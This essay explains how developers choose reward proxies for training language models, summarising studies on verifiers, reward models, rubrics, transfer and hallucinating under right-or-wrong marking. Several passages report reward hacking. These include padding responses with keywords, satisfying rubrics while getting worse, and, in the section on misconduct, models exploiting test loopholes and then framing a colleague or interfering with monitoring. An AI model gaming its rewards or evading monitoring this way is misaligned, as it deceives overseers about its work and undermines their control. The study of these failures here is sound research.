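In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using the same procedure and 5,000 prompts for each copy. Some copies got competition mathematics, and others got questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly scientific. For both kinds of question, the researchers tried a verifier and a reward model that never saw the right answer. Other copies got chat requests, such as one about affordable accommodation in Hong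 Kong. Only 4.4 per cent of these requests concerned mathematics or statistics.

The table shows three of their tests. MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a programming test. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of requests on which an AI judge picks the model's response over one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length.

| Training prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
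|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat with a reward model, rather than on mathematics with a verifier, lowered mathematics scores by 0.6 points and raised conversation scores by 31.3 points. A developer who tested only mathematics would have thought the two proxies were interchangeable.

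Neither the prompts nor the reward alone explains the 31 points. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. On questions from many subjects it added 12.7, probably because good answers to them can differ in more ways. Keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics prompts to chat prompts added 26.9. The table has no row for chat with a verifier, because a request for travel advice has no reference answer to check.

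The mathematics verifier checks only the final answer. A model can explain the right answer confusingly and still get full marks, so the score has construct underrepresentation as a measure of helpfulness. More questions of the same kind don't seem to help. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

The gain in mathematics from chat training is more surprising. The starting model probably had much of the ability already, since training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness. Tidier formatting can't explain the gain, because misformatted right answers made up only 1.8 per cent of the starting model's responses. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent. Mathematics training with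 the verifier still did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3 per cent against 11.7 for chat training.

The pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6 after training on chat. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 23.3 and 35.1. All these models are small, however, and the researchers tested only single replies without extended reasoning. They trained only one configuration twice, so they can say little about how much the results vary by chance.

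The AI judge is a bigger worry. The reward model was trained on preference data, and the judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, may favor similar answers. If so, part of the 31-point gap is score inflation, because chat training taught the model to write the kind of answers the judge rates highly. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, both scores fell, to 8.9 and 21.9, but the chat-trained model still won more than twice as often. This makes it unlikely that the first judge's particular preferences explain the whole result. But both AI judges may favor answers that human readers wouldn't, and the study had no human readers.

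Developers can also combine proxies. A copy trained on half mathematics and half chat, with the reward model scoring both, got 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. If developers train on one after the other, the order matters. Training on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

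### Recasting a request as a multiple-choice question

A developer who wants to keep the verifier can change the task until a verifier can mark it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. Their method works like this:

1. Take a request from an existing dataset that records which of two responses is better.
2. Show the model the request and both responses, in random order, labelled A and B.
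3. Let the model reason about them and choose one.
4. Give it 1 point if its choice matches the recorded preference and 0 if not.

A request for a story, which has no right answer, thus becomes a question with one. The researchers left out questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, because it had little to learn from them.

Multiple-choice questions train the model to judge answers, though the developers want it to write them. Norman Frederiksen had found that choosing a cause from a list and thinking of one were quite different skills. In preliminary runs, training on multiple-choice questions alone improved reasoning on open-ended tasks but made the model's responses much shorter. This is construct underrepresentation again, because choosing between A and B doesn't require developing an answer. To counteract it, Zhang and colleagues added some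 ordinary reward-model training, using a small set of prompts and a tenth of the weight.

They compared the combined method with reward-model training alone on seven tests of writing, chat and following instructions:

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | Mostly multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, trained to reason | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| 8B, trained to reason | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
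| 14B, not trained to reason | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The 3.29-point gain in the first row is encouraging, but the two training sets also contained different requests. When both methods used the same requests, the gain was 1.75 points. The average also mixes tests with very different scales, and AlpacaEval alone accounts for nearly half of the total gain.

The multiple-choice method also used the datasets' labels for which responses were preferred. To see whether those labels were enough on their own, the researchers trained another copy of the model on them with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. That copy averaged only 33.77. So practice at comparing responses probably does help a model write better ones, at least if the model already reasons before answering; it helps other models much less.

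### Building an answer key from good examples

Another way to keep a rule-based scorer is to let the model write freely and compare its response with good examples. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the result a reward chain in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, because the scorer checks an ordered series of features instead of one final answer.

For each request, the method starts with three reference responses written by a language model. A language model then lists the key points a response should cover and picks out keywords for each. It also writes short programs to check features of style, such as length and formatting, and gives each check a weight. During training, the reward is the average of a content score and a style score, and neither score requires a reward model.

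To calculate the content score for each key point, the scorer finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in the response and the reference, then divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. Suppose the request is for an argument about closing a town centre to cars, and the keywords for one key point in the reference are *air quality*, *bus routes* and *shop sales*. A response that mentions bus routes first, then air quality, then shop sales has two keywords in matching order, so it scores 2/3. A response that gives the full list three times has nine keywords, of which only three match, so it scores 3/9.

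A simpler scorer that only counted how many of the reference's keywords appear would give both responses full marks. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model with this scorer, it learned to write excessively long responses that covered more keywords. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended tests, compared with 31.1 for the ordered version. The padding is a case of construct-irrelevant variance, since the reward rose for reasons unrelated to better writing.

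The ordered reward chain did slightly better than the alternatives. It raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 9.6 to 31.1, compared with 28.8 for training with a reward model and 30.5 for imitating ten times as many reference responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward chain averaged 39.8 and the reward model 37.3. Compared with random rewards, the reward chain lengthened each training step by 0.71 per cent and the reward model by 8.28 per cent.

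The same caution about taste applies here, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and the checks, and a related model, GPT-4.1-mini, was a judge in the evaluation. But the reward chain also scored higher on IFEval (37.7 to 32.8), where programs check whether a response follows its instructions. Shared taste can't easily explain that difference. A more basic weakness is that the content score gives a good response no credit for points that none of the references made.

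These researchers also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using a verifier, which raised its mathematics average from 46.1 to 51.9 and its open-ended average from 9.6 to 22.6. Replacing half of the mathematics with open-ended requests, scored by reward chains, kept the mathematics average at 51.9 and raised the open-ended average to 30.7. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that mathematics training helps with conversation but leaves much of it untaught.

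### Transfer from mathematics and puzzles

Whether practice in mathematics carries over to other work also depends on how the model practises. Huan and colleagues surveyed more than 20 public models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in different ways. One copy used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Two others used supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitated a larger model's correct solutions. One set of solutions came from the larger model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

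| | Mathematics | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Imitating solutions from thinking mode | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitating solutions without it | 32.3 | 29.0 |

Anyone who looked only at the mathematics scores would see a small difference between the copy trained with reinforcement learning and the one trained to imitate long solutions. But on the non-reasoning tasks, which included answering questions in a conversation, using common sense and following instructions, the reinforcement learning copy improved, while the other lost more than half of its score.

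Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. That makes sense, since reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does, while imitation pulls it towards another model's habits. Reinforcement learning raised the starting model's score on the conversation test from 10 per cent to 28.2 per cent, but part of this apparent transfer could come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

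Logic puzzles are further from most useful work than mathematics is, but a program can check them just as easily. Earlier researchers had reported that training models on puzzles improved their mathematics. Some had also included mathematics in the training, and others had mainly tested whether the model's first attempt was right. First-attempt accuracy can rise either because a model solves new problems or because it has become more consistent on problems it could sometimes solve before.

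Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics, then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 hard olympiad problems. Before this training, the model solved 16 per cent of the problems at least once. It could hardly solve any of the puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reward. The researchers therefore started by having it imitate a stronger model's correct puzzle solutions, which raised its mathematics score to 23 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the puzzles then raised the score to 29 per cent.

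They also sorted the steps in the model's reasoning by type. After reinforcement learning, the model did more calculation on the olympiad problems, but the number of tentative ideas it proposed per attempt fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times it abandoned a failed approach and went back fell from 0.41 to 0.08. On the training puzzles, both kinds of step almost disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that the model had become good at recognizing the right approach to a puzzle, so trying others no longer earned any reward.

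In educational measurement terms, the puzzles had come to underrepresent problem solving. They still tested whether the model could carry out a plan, but rarely whether it could recover from a bad one, which hard mathematics often requires. The researchers then added a bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. The bonus restored much of the lost behaviour, and the score rose to 36 per cent.

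The total 20-point rise is good evidence that practice on one checkable task can help with a quite different one. But 7 of the points came from imitating a stronger model, and the bonus made only a modest difference to the model's first attempts. The gain on another set of competition problems was much smaller, from 46.3 per cent after imitation to 49.6 with the bonus. The model had also learned mathematics long before it was trained on puzzles. The puzzles probably taught it to search through what it had already learned, so they might do little for a model that had learned no mathematics.

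### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A model can also learn to bluff from a verifier. Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary marking encourages this.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer scores *p* on average. The model therefore gets the highest average score by always answering, even if it is guessing a stranger's birthday at random.

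Now subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer. Answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If the examiner wants answers only when the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, the right penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, this is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

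| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Two models might each have learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. Under ordinary marking, the guesser wins by 64 to 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores 64 − 108 = −44, and the model that abstained still scores 60. If the test is supposed to measure knowledge, the guesser's extra 4 points under ordinary marking are construct-irrelevant variance, because both models have learned the same number of answers.

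Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular AI evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They are mainly concerned with how such benchmarks influence developers, but the same incentive to guess arises when a verifier supplies the reward in training. A guess is sometimes rewarded, which makes the model more likely to guess again, while "I don't know" never is.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected this useful method.

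One proposed remedy is an "open rubric", which states the marking scheme in the question. A model can then do as students do, guessing when wrong answers lose no marks and holding back when they lose many. Without the marking scheme, GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and scored slightly below o4-mini on ordinary accuracy, although o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. When the scheme was stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

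Penalties for wrong answers don't remove every advantage that comes from something other than knowledge. If the university subtracted a third of a point for each wrong answer on its grammar test, blind guessing among four options would gain nothing on average. The student who guessed blindly on 20 questions would expect a total of 20 instead of 25. But her classmate, who had learned to rule out two options by their wording, would expect about 26.7 instead of 30, which is still about 6.7 more than a student who left those questions blank.

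In training, a penalty could also backfire if it comes too early. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time would lose an average of 1.8 points per answer, so it might learn to answer nothing and stop getting practice. A penalty works only as well as the model can judge its chances of being right. Better marking wouldn't remove the original source of the errors. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a model trained to predict text will make up facts even if all of the text is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, such a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training.

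### When exploiting a reward leads to other misconduct

A model can also learn to collect the reward without attempting the task, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check its code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit flawed rewards in programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They found that a change to the training prompts, called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misbehavior.

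In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with openly available models. They built programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings.

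The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials in a test scenario. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, hardly changed in the version with instructions. For comparison, the researchers trained copies on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Most of the models that could use the loopholes were more likely than these copies to frame a colleague or interfere with monitoring. The loopholes therefore seem to have caused some of the misconduct, though the researchers don't know why the effect varied so much.

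A loophole is a source of construct-irrelevant variance because it raises the reward without any improvement in programming. In schools, such a fault usually inflates scores and wastes some lessons. Here the training also changed how models behaved outside the task, which an audit test of programming would not detect.

The obvious remedy is to close loopholes before training, but Anthropic has warned that reward hacking is becoming harder to reduce. Inoculation prompting might limit the damage from any loopholes that remain. Golechha and colleagues also tested it, but their models misbehaved so rarely in those runs, and the margins of error were so wide, that they could conclude little about whether it worked.

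## Choosing a training task by its effects

Most of these results came from training copies of a model on different tasks and comparing what they learned. A developer can choose a training proxy the same way, in six steps:

1. Name the target capability.
2. Write down how each proxy is supposed to develop it.
3. Train copies of the same model on each proxy at equal cost.
4. Measure the copies on an audit that plays no part in training.
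5. Check for side effects on other abilities and behaviour.
6. Repeat the comparison at a larger scale.

### An example with research summaries

Suppose a company wants a model that summarises medical research for family doctors. Given a new paper, the model should write one page on what the study found, how far a doctor should trust it and whether it applies to her patients. The numbers in this example are invented.

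The company is considering two proxies. The first is a multiple-choice task in which the model reads a paper and two summaries and picks the better summary. The company makes each question by adding a fault to a copy of a good summary, such as changing "was linked to" to "caused", so a verifier can mark the answers. In the second, the model writes a summary and an AI judge checks it against a rubric of ten things it should contain, such as the number of patients, the main result and a limitation of the study.

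A model that learns to spot exaggerated claims may stop making them, so multiple-choice training should reduce exaggeration. Training with the rubric gives the model practice at writing, so it should reduce omissions. These predictions are worth recording because, if a proxy works for some other reason, the company can be less confident that it will work again on a bigger model.

Failed attempts can also be a source of proxies. In *TRACE* (2026), an AI system looks for abilities that a model lacked when it failed at a task, and the method then builds a small training environment for each ability. The resulting model also did slightly better than a conventionally trained one on a second benchmark that neither had trained on.

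Before training, the company checks that its starting model gets some of each task right but not all of it, as *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends. It then trains three copies of the model on each proxy. For the audit, the starting model and the six trained copies each summarize the same 60 new papers. Doctors give each of the 420 summaries one score out of 100, without knowing which model wrote it.

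| | Multiple choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before training | 62 | 48 |
| Reward after training | 75 | 88 |
| Gain in reward | +13 | +40 |
| Audit score before training | 50 | 50 |
| Audit scores of the three copies | 59, 61, 63 | 52, 54, 56 |
| Average gain on the audit | +11 | +4 |

Multiple choice did 7 points better than the rubric on the audit, though a developer who looked only at the rewards would choose the rubric. The doctors' comments suggest this is because the rubric copies now mention a limitation in every summary, usually a trivial one, but exaggerate as often as before.

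*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a medical experiment. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric, the same class of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. A model can satisfy every item on a rubric while getting worse at things the rubric omits, such as being concise.

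The company also has to check abilities it wasn't trying to change. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that scores for code editing, instruction following, long documents, factual reliability and mathematics stayed stable or rose slightly after training on a different kind of work. The company may not get the same result. Zhang and colleagues found that multiple-choice training alone made responses much shorter, and the company's copies now write letters too short to be useful. It could add some rubric-scored drafts to the multiple-choice training, but the mixture would be a new proxy and need its own audit.

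### Choosing tasks by measured transfer

Some developers already do much of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented language models, describes how the developers chose data for reinforcement learning. They trained an intermediate version of the model on one dataset at a time and watched its scores on separate tests over the first 500 to 1,000 training steps. Then they gave the better datasets more weight in the final mixture.

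Their results also show why they needed the separate tests. Training on a single kind of task earned more reward on that task than training on the mixture, but it didn't lead to better test scores. When they trained the model only on following precise instructions, it got better at that and worse at conversation. Training on the mixture improved instruction following without harming conversation.

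Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, measured transfer more systematically. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to act for a user in six simulated settings, one setting per copy, and tested every copy in all six. Scores run from 0 to 1. These are four of the copies:

| Training setting | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other five |
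|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace (buying at a good price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | +0.001 |
| Craigslist (haggling over one item) | 0.318 | 0.583 | +0.050 |
| Job Interview (agreeing terms of employment) | 0.479 | 0.594 | +0.026 |
| Calendar (arranging a meeting) | 0.301 | 0.540 | −0.060 |

Marketplace training produced by far the largest gain in its own setting and almost no average change elsewhere. That average includes a gain of 0.184 on Craigslist, which also involves haggling over a price, and a loss of 0.108 on Job Interview. So a company with a particular target should look at the effect on that target rather than an average. The amount of training wasn't quite equal, because the Marketplace and Craigslist copies had imitated examples before reinforcement learning.

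Hua and colleagues then used these measurements to decide in what order to train a single model on all six settings. They put Calendar first, for example, so that it couldn't damage skills the model learned later. The model averaged 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.56 for an order that reversed their main principles. The result is encouraging, but they tried only one random order, and they used the same six settings to plan the training and to evaluate it.

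*TRON* (2026), a study of visual tasks, reports that training carried over better to tasks that needed the same underlying ability than to tasks with a similar visual format. It recommends training on as wide a variety of tasks as possible when developers can't tell which abilities a future task will need. *Gym-V* (2026), which also studied visual tasks, found that geometry training slightly lowered scores on tasks that require working through an algorithm, probably because it taught the model to read the picture and answer immediately.

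A method that takes less computation estimates how much a model can still learn from each task. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) reports that a model can solve two tasks equally often at the start but improve much more on one of them with further training. The method compares the model's results early and late in a short trial run, then uses the more promising tasks more often. The evidence so far comes from mathematics and logic tasks marked right or wrong, so the method may not help with summaries.

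### Whether the procedure is circular

The company needed a proxy because it had no convenient measure of good summaries, but the fourth step requires such a measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in practice nobody can observe the true reward, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is improving or exploiting its judge's biases.

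But the company had no measure quick enough to use in training. Even the small models in Yin and colleagues' study needed 60 rounds of training with 1,024 scored responses in each, or 61,440 altogether. At 20 minutes per summary, a doctor would need over 20,000 hours to make that many judgments, or about ten years of full-time work. The audit's 420 judgments take 140 hours. Training also never uses the doctors' scores, so the model cannot learn what fools them.

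A few hundred judgments can be enough because the company only needs to compare averages. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each proxy's average comes from 180 summaries, so its standard error is about 20/√180, or 1.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two proxies is about 2. A gap of 7 points is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of 2 points could easily be. (This treats the judgments as independent, and three copies per proxy say only a little about how much training runs vary.)

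The reply works only if experts can recognise good work when they have enough time. If all the doctors share a mistaken belief about a treatment, collecting more of their judgments won't correct it. And if the target is advice whose results take ten years to appear, the company can't audit it this year.

A second AI judge can give early warning of problems between expert audits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. But both judges might increasingly overrate the same bad habit, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a doctor's opinion.

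An audit can share a weakness with the training even when it uses a different model. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models to bargain with AI buyers and tested them against two buyers not used in training. One small seller model's average score rose by 0.050, but most of the gain came against the buyer from the same model family as the training buyers. An audit with only that buyer would have made the seller look much better than it was.

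### Selecting against the audit

Keeping the audit out of training doesn't fully protect it, because the company still uses the audit to choose a proxy. Suppose the company tries 20 proxies that each really add 5 points, and the audit has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking proxy will appear to add about 8.7 points on average. With only two proxies, it would appear to add about 6.1. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible if some proxies really are better, but the company will overestimate that proxy's benefit.

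A second audit with new papers corrects this, provided the company uses it only on the winner. *SEAL* (2026) took a similar precaution, using one set of problems to choose among saved versions of a model and keeping a separate set of 400 for the final evaluation. Neal's proposal to separate schools' incentives from the measurement of their progress has the same advantage.

New papers won't correct a fault in the scoring. If doctors give extra points for a confident tone, a proxy that teaches that tone will have an advantage on every new set of papers. The final audit should therefore also use a different method. For example, doctors who have read only the summary could answer questions about the study.

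Using an audit to select a proxy puts much less pressure on the audit than training on its scores would. Choosing one of 20 proxies conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about what the audit rewards, far less than tens of thousands of scores could. But the pressure grows if developers read the results, redesign their proxies and run the same audit again every month.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

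The company wants to run its comparison on a small model and use the winner to train a large one. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the best data mixture found in small runs must still be the best when compared with untried mixtures and when used to train a full-size model, and that existing methods guarantee neither.

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text before any reinforcement learning. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that the relative importance of some kinds of text reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), a mixture predicted to be good beat one predicted to be bad on all three target tasks, in models with 30 million and 150 million parameters.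 But both models are very small, and the bad mixture was deliberately chosen to be easy to beat.

Even among models of the same size, the ranking of datasets can depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a dataset and found that slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, reversed which version was better. They argue that comparing datasets under identical settings is unfair, because developers will tune the final run's settings to the data they choose. When they trained a small model with a very low learning rate, the resulting ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a larger, carefully tuned model.

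That remedy may not suit reinforcement learning. At the lowest learning rate Tabacof and Joglekar tried, a model with 2.3 billion parameters gained only 0.001, while one with 31 billion gained 0.078. A company that tried only the small model at that rate would have concluded that the task taught nothing. Tripling the rate gave the small model a score 0.036 higher, with about half as many training steps. They trained each model once at each rate, and the smaller models had a different design, so size may not explain the whole pattern. For the company with the summaries, "equal cost" should probably mean the same tuning budget for each proxy, rather than the same settings.

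Side effects can also vary with model size. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on some problems made models worse at others, and that this decline tended to be more severe in a larger model. A small model passing the fifth step therefore doesn't show that a large one will.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how results change with the length of training. They found that methods which look better with little computing can be worse with a lot, and fitted a curve to predict when this will happen:

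gain = *G* / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *G* is the method's maximum gain, *M* is the computing needed to reach half of *G*, and *B* controls how steeply the gain rises. The company could fit the same curve to its audit scores. Suppose *B* is 1 for both proxies and the pilot used one unit of computing. Suppose also that multiple choice has a maximum gain of 12 points and reaches half of it after 0.09 units, while the rubric has a maximum gain of 24 points and reaches half of it after 5 units.

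| Computing | Multiple choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (the pilot) | +11 | +4 |
| 20 units | +12 | +19 |

The company would then have picked the wrong proxy for the full run based on the pilot. To notice this, it would need to audit the copies at several points during training. Four audits of all six copies would take 1,440 judgments.

Khatri and colleagues closely predicted one run's results at 100,000 hours of processor time from its first 50,000 hours. Predicting a full run from a twentieth of its length is much harder. Their curves also leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when progress is irregular, and they predict scores on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems. Nobody has shown that such curves predict transfer to open-ended work.

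AI models can also forecast training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first fifth of real runs, along with their settings and code. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last known value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on the smooth error curves of pretraining and imitation, but only 0.43 on the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. The models forecast only the training curves, so even a perfect forecast might have favoured the rubric.

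Cost limits how far developers can check. *FastMix* (2026) notes that very small models are available for testing pretraining data but not data for later stages of training, and its budget allowed only 64 pilot runs for each of two rival methods. The *Olmo 3* developers chose their mixture with a 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for a 32-billion-parameter one because they lacked the time and computing power to repeat the search. The larger model performed well, but without a comparison at that size, they couldn't know whether another mixture would have been better. The company could save money by dropping the clearly bad proxies after the pilot and comparing only the best two or three on a larger model. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model depends on the model it trains, so at least one of these later runs should start from the model the company intends to release.

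### Effects that appear only in use

Even a large run can't show everything that will happen after release. Doctors may ask about kinds of study that the audit didn't include. When Tabacof and Joglekar tested their sellers on used cars, a market they had left out of training, only two of eight gains were clearly above zero, though the sample was small.

The summaries may also change people's behaviour. Doctors who like them might stop opening the papers, and researchers might start writing papers to get a flattering summary. Training copies of a model can't reveal either change. The company could follow Messick's advice to forecast such effects, then watch for them by releasing the model gradually. It could give the new model to 100 medical practices chosen at random from 200, then compare how often doctors in each group open the original papers and how well they answer questions about recent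 research. If the doctors with the new model know less, even though they prefer its summaries, the company should return to the first step and reconsider whether a one-page summary was what they needed.
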